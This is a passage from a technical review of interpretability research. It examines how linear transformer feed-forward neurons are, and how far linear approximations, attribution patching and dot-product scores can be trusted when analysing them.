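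The same paper suggests that the small nonlinear errors of thousands of neurons average out. As in the toy layer of 1,000 neurons, averaging makes the layer more linear only if the errors cancel more than the linear parts do, which doesn't happen with random output weights. The paper also cites the good performance of bilinear layers as a sign that models need little nonlinearity, but bilinear neurons are far from linear.

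When Jha and Reagen let a small model learn its own slope for negative inputs, it ended up with ReLUs rather than linear activations. We would expect the opposite if linear neurons were easier to learn and nearly as useful.

### Staying close to the starting weights

Millidge's argument about starting weights draws on the theory of the neural tangent kernel (NTK). Very wide networks can fit their training data with tiny changes to each weight. If $\theta_0$ is the list of all starting weights and $\theta$ the list after training, a first-order approximation is then accurate:

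$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)$$

The kernel is the dot product of the gradients $\nabla_\theta f$ for two inputs, and in this regime it stays fixed during training.

As another commenter pointed out, this approximation is linear in the weights but not in the input $x$. We can see the difference in a single ReLU neuron. Let $z_0$ be its pre-activation with the starting weights, and $w$ and $b$ its trained weights and bias. The approximation becomes

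$$a\approx\begin{cases}w\cdot\hat{x}+b & \text{if } z_0>0\\ 0 & \text{if } z_0<0\end{cases}$$

The neuron still switches on and off, and its initial weights determine when. So even if the theory described transformers perfectly, it wouldn't imply that their neurons are linear in the residual stream. A layer whose weights hardly changed during training would keep roughly the R² it had at initialization.

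For GPT-2 we can estimate that starting value. OpenAI drew the input weights randomly with a standard deviation of 0.02 and set the biases to zero. The normalised stream has length $\sqrt{768}\approx27.7$, so the pre-activations have mean 0 and a standard deviation of about 0.55. If they are Gaussian, the earlier formula for GELU gives an R² of 0.81, and with random output weights the whole layer has about the same R². In Whipp's measurements of the trained model, nine of the twelve layers are clearly below 0.81. Two are clearly above it, and in both a single output direction accounts for most of the fit. If the estimate is roughly right, training made most of GPT-2's feed-forward layers less linear.

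The commenters mainly replied that real networks don't stay in this regime. *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (2023) notes that the proofs assume layers much wider than the number of training examples, while language models train on billions or trillions of tokens. One proof requires a width that grows at least with the sixth power of the number of layers, so doubling the depth multiplies the required width by at least 64. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022), a survey, adds that the limiting kernel stays fixed only if researchers scale the weights in a way that is rare in practice. In *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) found that the kernels of realistic networks kept changing through most of training. The networks also improved faster with more data than their kernels did, even kernels taken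 after some training.

The theory also leaves out feature learning, which *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) calls its most widely discussed shortcoming. According to *Identifying good directions to escape the NTK regime* (2022), each neuron's weights change so little in the NTK regime that the network can't adapt to low-dimensional structure in its data. A neuron that detects "social security" would have to be almost fully formed in the random starting weights. Millidge accepted that his explanation was wrong in its specifics, though he still thinks the theory is useful at a coarse level.

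Another commenter suspected that researchers find linear structure because linear algebra is the tool they know best, a worry Millidge also lists. This applies to much of his evidence, since a successful linear probe doesn't measure what it missed. The worry is weaker for R², which measures how much of the output a linear fit leaves out.

### Does interference favour a line or a threshold?

The most specific argument for linear responses also came from a commenter, and it starts from superposition. If a neuron's score is $s+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the interference from other features, its activation is approximately

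$$f(s+\varepsilon)\approx f(s)+f'(s)\,\varepsilon$$

If interference changes a neuron's score $s$ by $\varepsilon$, the output of a linear neuron with slope 1 changes by $\varepsilon$ whatever the value of $s$, while the output of a neuron that squares its score changes by about $2s\varepsilon$. With $s=3$ and $\varepsilon=0.16$, the squaring neuron's error is about 1, six times the original interference. The commenter concluded that strongly nonlinear ways of storing information would be fragile.

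But this argument applies only to steep functions. ReLU has a slope of 0 or 1, so it never amplifies interference, and it removes interference when its input is below zero. GELU's slope never exceeds 1.13. Gated neurons can amplify interference more, because a gate value of 3 triples any interference in the dot-product score. Most current models use gated neurons anyway, so amplified interference evidently isn't harmful enough to rule out nonlinear neurons.

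The opposite argument is that neurons need a threshold to remove interference. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) trained small networks to compress many features into a few dimensions and reconstruct them. A linear network never lowers its loss by representing more features than it has dimensions. With a ReLU, negative interference adds no loss as long as only one feature is present at a time.

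Which argument applies depends on how often features occur together. Take a stream with a single entry and two features that are each 0 or 1:

- **The features always occur together.** The stream stores $(f_1+f_2)/\sqrt2$, and each output neuron multiplies it by $1/\sqrt2$. The result is $\tfrac12f_1+\tfrac12f_2$, which equals both features. The interference supplies half of the correct answer, and the neurons are exactly linear.
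- **The features never occur together.** The stream stores $f_1-f_2$. The neurons compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(f_1-f_2)=f_1$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(f_2-f_1)=f_2$, again without error. If each feature occurs on 10% of tokens, the best linear fit has an R² of only 0.56.
- **The features are independent.** If each occurs on 10% of tokens, the ReLU solution still works except on the 1% of tokens where both are present and cancel out.

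Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) work out the general case in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. If a few directions contain most of the features' variance, a linear solution can reconstruct the features well with squared weights that add up to the number of dimensions. A solution that filters out interference with a ReLU needs squared weights that add up to roughly the number of features, which is larger. Weight decay therefore favours the linear solution, as does having few dimensions. Rare, weakly correlated features favour the ReLU solution.

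In a test with 12 features whose correlations formed a circle, ReLU networks with fewer than six dimensions learned the same solution as a linear network. Networks with six to ten dimensions instead put pairs of features in opposite directions and used the ReLU to separate them. With twelve dimensions, every feature had its own direction and there was no interference.

Prieto and colleagues then trained networks to reconstruct which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages of Wikipedia. With 200 dimensions, words with related meanings clustered, so that "December" could help reconstruct "Christmas". The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but weight decay restored them. By contrast, Gurnee and colleagues report that toy models seem to avoid overlap between features that tend to occur together. Prieto and colleagues' results differ from earlier work in a similar way, which they attribute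 to the simpler correlations in that work. Those correlations didn't concentrate the variance in a few directions.

Language models probably meet both sets of conditions to some extent. Their features are correlated and developers usually train them with weight decay, but many features are rare. A neuron can also combine the two mechanisms, with weights that use the correlations and a negative bias that removes the remaining interference. Such a neuron would still be nonlinear over all tokens. The low activity of neurons in trained ReLU models suggests that thresholds matter in those models. But these toy networks only reconstruct their inputs, while a feed-forward layer also has to compute new features.

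### How linearity changes during training

Belrose and Rigg tracked linearity through training in a small image classifier with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. It learned to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images. At each saved checkpoint, they computed the best linear and quadratic fits to the whole network and the share of the output's variance that each left unexplained (1 − R²). For these fits, they used inputs sampled from a mixture of Gaussians with the same means and covariances as the ten digit classes, instead of real digits.

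Belrose and Rigg expected the linear fit to start out good and get steadily worse, but its unexplained variance fell for the first few hundred steps, perhaps because training was removing random noise from the starting weights. Between 500 and 1,000 steps it began to rise sharply, and kept rising until about step 4,000. The quadratic fit's unexplained variance stayed nearly flat over the same period, and the fit still explained more than 95% of the variance at the end of training. They conclude that the network first learned linear features and then mostly quadratic ones.

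The early fall disappeared when predicted class probabilities were compared instead of raw outputs, but the later rise did not. The exact timing probably depends on the training schedule, since the learning rate increased over the first 1,000 steps. The linear part also remained important. Removing four directions that the linear fit used, out of 784 input dimensions, lowered the network's accuracy to below 50%.

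This supports a simplicity bias, but one that makes networks linear early in training and less linear later. It shows that a ReLU network can behave this way, but feed-forward layers in transformers may not. A linear classifier can recognise about nine in ten MNIST digits, so a network can learn much of the task before it needs to be nonlinear. The network's inputs also stay the same throughout training, while a transformer layer's inputs change as the earlier layers learn. The fit describes the whole network, so it doesn't show how linear the individual neurons were.

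No published study appears to have measured the R² of feed-forward layers alone across a language model's training checkpoints. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that linearity scores fell during pretraining, but those scores include the residual stream carried over from before each block, so they don't show how the feed-forward layers themselves changed. The scores rose during fine-tuning, which is the best available evidence that some kinds of training make a block's updates more linear, although those updates include attention.

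The closest evidence on neurons comes from Zhu and colleagues' small squared-ReLU model, whose neurons became much less active during training. If the pre-activations were Gaussian, this drop in activity would lower an average neuron's R² from 0.51 to 0.24.

The missing measurement, of how each layer's linearity changes during training, would take little compute. The Pythia models each have 154 public checkpoints, and Whipp's method needs only tens of thousands of tokens per fit. Applying the method to every checkpoint would show whether the near-linear layers were linear from the start or became so, and whether the other layers lost their linearity early or late in training.

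## How far does a linear approximation around one input reach?

A linear approximation around one input is usually accurate for small changes to the residual stream but unreliable for changes as large as the difference between two tokens' vectors. In several models, moving the stream gradually from one token's vector to another's hardly affects the output for much of the way and then changes it abruptly, so the slope at the starting point can be almost useless for predicting the final output. Nearly all the measurements are of whole layers or models, but the approximation is easiest to understand for a single neuron.

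### The slope at one input

A ReLU neuron's pre-activation is zero along a flat boundary in the space of normalised streams. A layer's thousands of boundaries divide that space into regions. Within each region the same neurons are active, so the layer's output is exactly a matrix times the normalised stream, plus a constant. The blog post *Because of LayerNorm, Directions in GPT-2 MLP Layers are Monosemantic* points out that lengthening a stream never moves it across a boundary, because normalisation discards its length, but changing its direction can. With GELU, the slope changes gradually around each boundary.

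The linear regions are tiny. In a layer of 3,072 ReLU neurons with random input weights and no biases, rotating the residual stream vector by one degree switches about 17 neurons on or off, because a random boundary separates two directions an angle $\theta$ apart with probability $\theta/180°$. If biases keep each neuron inactive on 97% of tokens and pre-activations are Gaussian, about 3 neurons still switch. But a neuron's activation is close to zero when it switches, so the layer's output doesn't jump and only its slope changes, by that neuron's contribution.

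To get the slope, write the layer's output as $F(\hat{x})=\sum_i f(w_i\cdot\hat{x}+b_i)\,v_i$ plus a constant. Adding a small vector $\delta$ to the normalised stream changes neuron $i$'s pre-activation by $w_i\cdot\delta$ and its activation by about $f'(z_i)\,(w_i\cdot\delta)$, so

$$F(\hat{x}+\delta)\approx F(\hat{x})+\sum_i f'(z_i)\,v_i w_i^{\top}\delta$$

The sum of the terms $v_iw_i^{\top}$, each weighted by its neuron's slope, is the layer's Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of each output entry with respect to each input entry. *From Black-Box to White-Box* (2025) derives the same structure for feed-forward networks in general, with the activation functions' slopes in a diagonal matrix between the weights. The best linear fit over many Gaussian inputs also has this form, but with each neuron's slope averaged over all tokens. For a ReLU layer, the Jacobian at one input is the product of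 the two weight matrices with the inactive neurons removed.

The next table applies the approximation to one neuron, starting from different pre-activations.

| Starting pre-activation | Change in pre-activation | ReLU: predicted change in activation | ReLU: true change | GELU: predicted change | GELU: true change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.51 | −0.51 |
| 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.29 | −0.19 |
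| −3 | +4 | 0 | 1 | −0.05 | 0.85 |

Far above the threshold, the prediction is almost perfect. Close to the threshold, the same step produces an error for both functions, but the error is smaller for GELU. GELU's second derivative never exceeds 0.8, so its error is at most $0.4\,(w\cdot\delta)^2$. In the last row, the neuron starts far below its threshold, and its slope there can't be used to predict that a larger change would activate it.

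The residual stream affects both scores of a gated neuron, $g$ and $s$, so a small change $\delta$ in the stream changes the activation $f(g)\,s$ by about $f(g)\,(w\cdot\delta)+s\,f'(g)\,(w_g\cdot\delta)$. Multiplying the neuron's input weights by its output weights leaves out the second term, even if the product is scaled by the gate's current value, $f(g)$.

For a whole ReLU layer with random weights and no biases, we can calculate how the error grows as the stream turns.

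| Angle between old and new stream | Neurons that switch | Share of the squared output change that the approximation misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1° | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| 10° | 5.6% | 8% |
| 40° | 22% | 33% |
| 90° | 50% | 73% |

Two unrelated random vectors are about 90° apart, so even in an untrained layer, the slope at one predicts little about the output at the other.

### How normalisation limits the approximation

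The formulas above start from the normalised stream. A researcher who changes the raw stream also changes the number that normalisation divides by. If $x$ is the centred stream and $u$ is the vector of length 1 that points the same way, a small change $\delta$ alters the normalised stream by

$$\frac{\sqrt{d}}{\lVert x\rVert}\,\big(\delta-(u\cdot\delta)\,u\big)$$

The subtraction removes the part of $\delta$ that lies along the stream. This is correct for tiny changes, because lengthening the stream has no effect, but it can be very wrong when a researcher removes a component that makes up much of the stream.

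In a simple example, the stream has two entries, $(3,1)$, and normalisation only rescales it to length 1. An earlier layer contributed $(3,0)$, and we want to know how removing that contribution would change the scores of two neurons, one that reads the first entry and one that reads the second. We can estimate the change using the full slope, or we can freeze the divisor, which means treating it as a constant.

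| Neuron reads | True change in score | Prediction with frozen divisor | Prediction from the full slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| First entry | −0.95 | −0.95 | −0.09 |
| Second entry | +0.68 | 0 | +0.28 |

Freezing predicts the effect on the first neuron exactly but completely misses the effect on the second. The full slope predicts the right direction for both, but underestimates the size of the effect by a factor of ten for one neuron and by a factor of more than two for the other.

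Freezing the divisor also causes large errors in direct logit attribution, a common method for estimating how much a component contributes directly to the next-token prediction. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared this estimate with the true effect of subtracting each attention head's output from the final stream of GPT-2 small. The average error was 49% of the average effect. They then replaced the divisors with constants, one normalisation step at a time, while fine-tuning the model. The error in the resulting model was zero because its final step is linear.

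Models can evidently work without this nonlinearity. Across the four sizes of GPT-2, removing it raised the loss on filtered web text by 0.03 to 0.10, or about 3% to 10% in perplexity, compared with the best version that kept it. Longer fine-tuning did not eliminate the difference.

### Explaining sparse autoencoder features

In 2024, interpretability researchers used the slope of a feed-forward layer to explain how small transformers compute sparse autoencoder features. They studied five features across a one-layer and a two-layer GELU model. For each feature, they chose a token on which it was strongly active and differentiated the feature's score with respect to the residual stream entering the feed-forward layer. This gave them a direction in the stream that should raise the score. They then took the dot product of that direction with each token embedding to find which tokens should activate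 the feature.

Judging from lists of its most active examples, one feature seemed to respond only to an opening parenthesis followed by an apostrophe, as in computer code. The slope also gave a high score to an unrelated Hindi character, and when the researchers put that character into a prompt, the feature did activate, though less strongly.

Another feature responded to the ending "'t", as in "doesn't". The researchers took sentences that began "The quick brown fox" and ended in different tokens, and added the feature's direction to the residual stream at the last token. They also measured the cosine similarity between each sentence's slope and the slope for "doesn't".

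| Last token | Feature's score before | Increase after adding the direction | Similarity of slopes, divisor frozen | Similarity of slopes, normalisation included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| testing | −1.45 | 2.89 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| test | −0.95 | 3.41 | 0.79 | 0.35 |
| eat | −0.64 | 4.36 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| will | 1.11 | 5.05 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| dont | 2.52 | 6.11 | 0.96 | 0.82 |

The same vector has twice the effect on "dont" as on "testing". If the layer and its normalisation were linear, the increases would all be equal and the similarities would all be 1. The direction still works somewhat on every token, so even inputs on which the feature is off partly share the slope.

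The two-layer model gave a similar result for a feature that responds to the apostrophe before a value in a Python dictionary. The average similarity between slopes was 0.70 among the 24 examples with the highest scores, 0.31 among the 24 with the lowest, and 0.11 between the two groups. An average slope over active examples can therefore describe when this feature becomes more active, but not what turns it on.

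On strongly active examples, causal tests such as deleting the token embedding or the attention output mostly changed the features as the slopes predicted. For the dictionary feature, the agreement fell sharply once weakly active examples were included. Freezing the divisor improved the predictions for some features but eliminated the agreement for one that responds to "it is".

The "'t" feature shows how the method can mislead. Based on the slope in one example, attention to real tokens accounted for only 0.34 of the feature's score. But replacing the attention output with its value from a prompt where the feature was inactive changed the score by 1.12. In the dictionary example, based on the slope, moving the embedding from the apostrophe towards "VERY" should have raised the feature. The feature rose at first but fell further along.

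The researchers described this two-week project as preliminary, and it covered five features in two tiny models, which is too few to tell how often the method works. Each slope also combines the effects of many neurons, so it doesn't measure how linear any one neuron was.

### An exact reconstruction at a single input

In *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, James Golden (2025) reproduced the outputs of entire language models using only one matrix per input token. For models up to Qwen 3 14B, multiplying each token's embedding by its matrix and adding the results gave the model's final vector with a relative error below $10^{-13}$. The method doesn't show local linearity in the sense of this section, although an earlier version of the paper was titled *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*.

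The method writes each nonlinear step as the input multiplied by a factor that depends on the input. For SiLU the factor is the logistic function, for normalisation it is one over the stream's length, and for attention it is the set of weights in a sum of vectors that are linear in the stream. Golden runs the model once, freezes the factors at the values they took, and differentiates the resulting function to get the "detached Jacobian". Every remaining step is linear and, without biases, adds no constants, so multiplying the detached Jacobian by the original input must return the original output.

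The reconstruction is therefore guaranteed to be exact at the chosen input. For example, if we write $z^2$ as $z \cdot z$ and freeze one factor at 3, we get the linear function $3z$, which is exact at $z=3$. But the slope of $z^2$ there is 6, so $3z$ is wrong even for small changes in $z$, and at $z=-3$ it gives −9 instead of 9. For SiLU at $z=1$, the frozen factor is 0.73, while the true slope is 0.93. The remaining error in Golden's reconstruction behaves like rounding error. The arXiv version of *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* reports a discrepancy of about $10^{-6}$, compared with less than $10^{-13}$ in the later double-precision calculations.

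The ordinary Jacobian contains the model's true slopes, but multiplying it by the input reproduces the output very poorly. Normalisation alone would be enough to cause this. Its slope in the direction of its input is zero, so multiplying its Jacobian by the input gives zero rather than the normalised stream. Reproducing the output therefore requires a different matrix from the one that predicts how the output changes.

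Golden accepts that the detached Jacobian is accurate only at the input he computed it for, and writes that it becomes extremely different a short distance away. He thinks this matters less for language models because their inputs are always tokens from a fixed vocabulary, never points in between. This is reasonable if the aim is to describe one prediction. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the main directions of the matrices correspond to words like "bridge", "highway" and "only", which summarise what contributed to that prediction.

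Golden also used the matrices to steer models. He computed a detached Jacobian at a middle layer for "The Golden Gate", applied it to the embeddings of a new prompt, and mixed the result into the new prompt's residual stream. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with "Golden Gate Bridge". Golden takes this as evidence that the matrix captures meaning, and he may be right. But the steering works because the matrix is specific to the phrase it came from. If it had been a good approximation for the new prompt, it would have reproduced that prompt's usual stream and changed nothing.

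True slopes can vary much less than this suggests. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) compared the Jacobians of Gemma-2-2B's layers for different inputs. At each layer, a few directions dominated, and their strengths were very similar across inputs. Matrices with the same strengths can still differ, as different rotations do, so the paper also compared the dominant directions and found them aligned enough to use in steering. In ten steering runs, the error of the linear approximation stayed within the paper's theoretical limit.

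### Moving from one input to another

In *Activation Plateaus & Sensitive Directions in GPT2*, Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024) rotated a residual stream vector of GPT-2 small in random directions while keeping its length constant. They used the vector after the first block, at the last token of a ten-token text. The model's predicted probabilities barely changed until the angle reached about 40°. When they started from artificial random vectors instead of real ones, they found no such flat stretch.

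They also found that turning towards another real stream had an effect at smaller angles than turning in a random direction. Heimersheim later became less confident in this second result, because follow-up work suggested that a poor baseline might explain much of it.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, measured how the output changes between two real inputs in Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They recorded the residual stream vectors $A$ and $B$ after the first layer at the last token of two prompts. They then replaced $A$ with $A+\alpha(B-A)$ for 50 values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 and measured how far the model's final vector moved from its value at $\alpha=0$. If the rest of the model were linear, this distance would be proportional to $\alpha$.

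For "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "in", the distance in Qwen2-0.5B stayed nearly flat as $\alpha$ increased, then jumped and flattened again. For two sentences ending in "mist" and "dust", it rose almost in proportion to $\alpha$. Janiak and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts from English books. The typical jump was sharper in larger models and after more training, and models with random weights were close to linear. Janiak and colleagues mention similar results for GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama, but not for Gemma, which might be one reason the Jacobians of Gemma-2-2B were so similar.

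The jumps don't correspond to individual neurons crossing their thresholds. In the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B, hundreds or thousands of the 4,864 gate scores changed sign between the two prompts, but the output usually jumped only once. Most of these sign changes evidently have little effect on the final vector, at least individually.

*Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, a 2025 post, traces the flat stretches in GPT-2 Large to its feed-forward layers. It repeats the interpolation while holding either the attention outputs or the feed-forward outputs at their averages over the path. Holding the attention outputs constant made little difference, but holding the feed-forward outputs constant removed the flat stretches completely. The flat stretches also persisted in the version of GPT-2 Large without layer normalisation that Baroni and colleagues had trained, so normalisation isn't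 necessary.

The effect builds up gradually across layers. The more layers there were between the interpolation and the measurement, the flatter the plateaus and the sharper the jump. No single layer has to be abrupt, because 35 blocks that each increased the distance between two nearby streams by only 10% would together increase it by a factor of 28. Consistent with this, the slopes of the feed-forward layers were largest around the jump, and more neurons switched on or off there per unit of distance. The detailed plots cover only a couple of prompt pairs, and the slope measure combines all directions, not just the direction of the path, so this is better evidence about where the jumps arise than about how common they are.

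One possible explanation is error correction. If thresholds remove interference from other features, small disturbances should have little effect until they are large enough to resemble a real feature. Heimersheim and Mendel designed their experiment to test this idea, but a commenter replied that any model that represents features as directions and makes sensible predictions should give similar results. Also, a stream halfway between "very" and "in" may never occur in normal use, so these experiments partly measure how models handle unnatural inputs.

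A plateau is an almost perfectly linear region with a slope near zero. The linear approximation at one end correctly predicts that small changes have almost no effect, but it predicts the same for large changes and so misses the jump.

### Errors in attribution patching

Activation patching is a standard way to find out which components of a model matter for a prediction. A researcher runs the model on two matched prompts, replaces one component's activation from the first with its value from the second, and measures how much the output changes. This takes a separate run for every component. Attribution patching replaces all those runs with one calculation of slopes. If $M$ is the output of interest, $a$ the component's activation and $\delta$ the difference between the two activations, it estimates the effect as

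$$M(a+\delta)-M(a)\approx\nabla M(a)\cdot\delta$$

The accuracy of this estimate varies widely. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), the estimates for connections between components explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects and were, on average, about twice as large. For one outlying connection, the true effect levelled off as the activation moved towards its new value, so extrapolating from the initial slope overestimated it. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), which studied models that control robots, estimated and true effects had a correlation of 0.95 in GR00T N1.7 but only 0.09 in π0.5. For some changes to the input, the estimates were reasonable in early layers but increasingly too small in later ones.

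Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, split the error into a quadratic part and a remainder:

$$\text{error}=\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta+\text{remainder}$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$. They conclude that most of the error comes from the rest of the network's response to the change, and not from the curvature of the component itself. For a neuron with activation $a=f(z)$, the chain rule separates these two sources:

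$$\frac{d^2M}{dz^2}=\frac{dM}{da}\,f''(z)+\frac{d^2M}{da^2}\,f'(z)^2$$

The first term comes from the neuron's own activation function and the second from everything after it. If a researcher patches the activation rather than the pre-activation, only the curvature after the neuron contributes to the error. A large error in attribution patching is therefore poor evidence that the patched neuron is nonlinear.

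In three model families, Zhang and Wang found that the network's curvature was 2 to 66 times the neuron's own $f''(z)$, and that the two were almost uncorrelated. Using $f''(z)$ to correct the estimates gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction. But the correction they describe, $\tfrac12f''(z)\,\delta^2$, omits the factor $dM/da$, which converts a change in the neuron's activation into a change in the output. The comparison therefore mixes two different units, so the ratios and the 750% figure are little evidence of how the error divides between the neuron and the rest of the network.

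Their own correction avoids this problem because it computes the quadratic term for the whole network. It takes about three times as much computation as an ordinary slope calculation. For large changes, they divide the path into several steps and recalculate the slope and curvature at each one. With five steps, this reduced the error by up to 82% in Llama 3.1 8B.

Normalisation seems to be a minor cause. Baroni and colleagues found that removing it from their models did not significantly improve the accuracy of attribution patching, although researchers had expected it to. Plateaus also persist without normalisation, which fits this result.

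To save computation, Zhang and Wang suggest correcting only the components for which the quadratic term is large relative to the first estimate. This should catch many errors, but it could fail on a plateau, where the slope and curvature can both be close to zero even if the output jumps further along the path. Recalculating at several points would help if one of them fell near the jump. Otherwise, one would have to run the model with the new activation to see the effect.

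## Can a dot product with a neuron's input weights predict its response?

The dot product of a plain ReLU or GELU neuron's input weights with the whole normalised stream determines the neuron's response exactly, once we add the bias and apply the activation function. But researchers usually use only one part of the stream, such as a token embedding or an attention head's output, and treat the result as the strength of the neuron's response to that part. This score measures the part's contribution to the pre-activation, which can differ greatly from its effect on the activation. The score is most reliable when the neuron is far above its threshold. No published study appears to report how strongly such scores correlate with individual neurons' measured activations.

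### What the score measures

Researchers compute the dot product of a neuron's input weights with a concept's direction, a token's embedding, or the vector an attention head adds to the residual stream. They take a large positive value to mean that the concept, token or head activates the neuron.

If we hold the normalisation's divisor fixed, the dot product predicts a vector's effect on the pre-activation exactly, because the pre-activation is then the bias plus the sum of the contributions from the token's embedding and every earlier component. If a head contributes 2, removing its vector lowers the pre-activation by 2. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) uses this sum in a method for tracing predictions back through a model. It treats the divisor as a constant for each token, because otherwise the contributions would not be additive.

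### Dividing the credit

The activation function breaks this simple accounting. The table shows a ReLU neuron that receives contributions from two attention heads.

| Bias | Contributions | Activation | Activation without the first head | Activation without the second head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 2 and 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| +5 | 2 and 2 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| 0 | 4 and −3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | 3 and −4 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

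With a bias of −3, removing either head reduces the activation to zero, so the two separate effects add up to twice the activation. With a bias of +5, removing either head lowers the activation by exactly 2, as the dot products predict. In the last row, the first head contributes 3 to the pre-activation, but removing it doesn't change the activation because the neuron is off either way.

Chen and colleagues divide credit for a neuron's activation among earlier components in proportion to their contributions, leaving out the bias. Each head would get half the credit in the first two rows. This seems fair when the bias is −3, since the neuron needs both heads to activate. When the bias is +5, the heads share credit for an activation of 9, although the neuron would output 5 with neither head.

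Contributions that nearly cancel are another problem. In the third row, a proportional rule would give the first head 400% of the credit and the second −300%. Chen and colleagues limit this by dividing each contribution by at least 80% of the sum of their absolute values, which gives 71% and −54%. To check the credit that reaches the input tokens, they deleted tokens from most to least important and compared the effect with that of the reverse order. With the limit, deleting the most important tokens first had the larger effect on all 15 short prompts, compared with only 53% of them without it, which is about what one would expect by chance.

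They also tested whether dot products predict how much perplexity rises when a component's output is subtracted from the inputs of later feed-forward layers. To score each component, they multiplied its output by those layers' input weights and added up the lengths of the results. In five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the average rank correlation between the score and the rise in perplexity, among components in the same layer, was between 0.86 and 0.96.

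This is good evidence that the scores can rank whole components, but it doesn't show how well they work for single neurons. It may also make the scores look better than they are, because Chen and colleagues chose five components per layer with widely spread scores, which are easier to rank than five random ones. Longer vectors also tend to have higher scores and do more damage when removed, so length alone might predict the damage nearly as well.

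The scores agreed less well with earlier experiments on GPT-2 small, which used prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the model should continue with a number above 32. Researchers had intervened on the model and identified six attention heads that feed-forward layer 8 relied on. In Chen and colleagues' ranking of 74 earlier components by credit, these heads came between 10th and 44th. Without the components of layer 0, they came between 2nd and 31st out of 60.

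Chen and colleagues found that layer-0 components receive a lot of credit on every prompt, and compared these components to a bias. As in the example above, a component that contributes 2 on every token shifts a neuron's threshold just as a bias of 2 would. Its large contribution doesn't explain why the neuron responds to one token and not another.

### Order and proportion

If one token gives a ReLU neuron a higher pre-activation than another, its activation is at least as high. The full dot-product score therefore ranks tokens correctly for a single ReLU neuron, which is enough to find the tokens that activate it most, even though the neuron is nonlinear.

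However, the ranking contains many ties. If a neuron is active on a share $p$ of tokens, the rank correlation between its pre-activation and its activation is

$$\sqrt{1-(1-p)^3}$$

whatever the distribution of the pre-activations, as long as no two are equal. By our calculation, this is 0.94 for a neuron that is active half the time but only 0.30 for one that is active on 3% of tokens. The second neuron never reverses two tokens, but 97% of them are tied at zero. A low rank correlation is therefore not evidence that the score puts a ReLU neuron's tokens in the wrong order.

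GELU reverses the order of pre-activations that are both below about −0.75. Suppose a GELU neuron's pre-activation is Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and is positive on 6% of tokens, like the earlier example based on Falcon. We estimate a rank correlation of about −0.6 between its pre-activation and its activation, so a higher pre-activation usually goes with a *lower* activation. The reversed activations all lie between −0.17 and 0, and GELU still ranks the positive pre-activations correctly, so a list of the neuron's most active tokens would not show the reversal. In gated neurons, the gate can reverse the order at any score.

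These results assume that we know the full pre-activation, but a token embedding or a single head supplies only part of it. Suppose one contribution accounts for a quarter of the pre-activation's variance and is independent of the rest, and both are Gaussian. Ranking two random tokens by that contribution orders their pre-activations correctly only two thirds of the time.

Scores are even harder to compare across neurons, because neurons can have different biases. A neuron with a score of 4 and a bias of −5 is off, while one with a score of 1 and no bias is on. The scores also depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. If we double a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias and halve its output weights, its score doubles but its effect on the stream stays the same. A better way to compare neurons' effects on the stream is to multiply each neuron's activation by the length of its output weight vector,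 or by that vector's component in the direction of interest.

### Which attention heads activate a neuron?

In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) used dot products to trace a neuron's activity back to attention heads. From each of the last five layers of GPT-2 Large, they selected 40 neurons whose output weights strongly promote a particular token. For each neuron, they kept the 20 prompts out of 10,000 that activated it most, and shortened them as far as they could while preserving 80% of the activation. They then took the dot product of each head's output with the neuron's input weights, and called a head active if its score was more than two standard deviations above the average.

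Some heads were active only in certain contexts. For a neuron that promotes "number", one head was active in phrases such as "peaked at number one" and another in ones such as "passport number". To test this more systematically, Neo and colleagues had GPT-4 describe when each head was active and then use the description to classify ten new prompts. The average score was 0.575, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. Some descriptions did much better, but a typical one was of little use. GPT-4 often failed to notice when a head responded to repeated phrases, so heads with poor descriptions may still have had a clear function.

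This setting favours dot products. Neo and colleagues compare heads for one neuron on one prompt at a time, so the bias, the length of the input weights and the normalisation divisor are the same for every head. They also study only prompts that strongly activate the neuron, where GELU is close to a straight line with slope 1. Removing a head's contribution should lower the activation by about as much as the score predicts, unless the removal takes the neuron below its threshold. They acknowledge that neurons may behave differently on other prompts.

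Neo and colleagues checked the scores by setting heads' outputs to zero. The probability of the neuron's token fell more on prompts where the head had been active than on other prompts. The difference was statistically significant in all three GPT-2 models they tested, with p-values between about $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-23}$, but the drops were small. They suggest that other heads may have compensated for the missing output.

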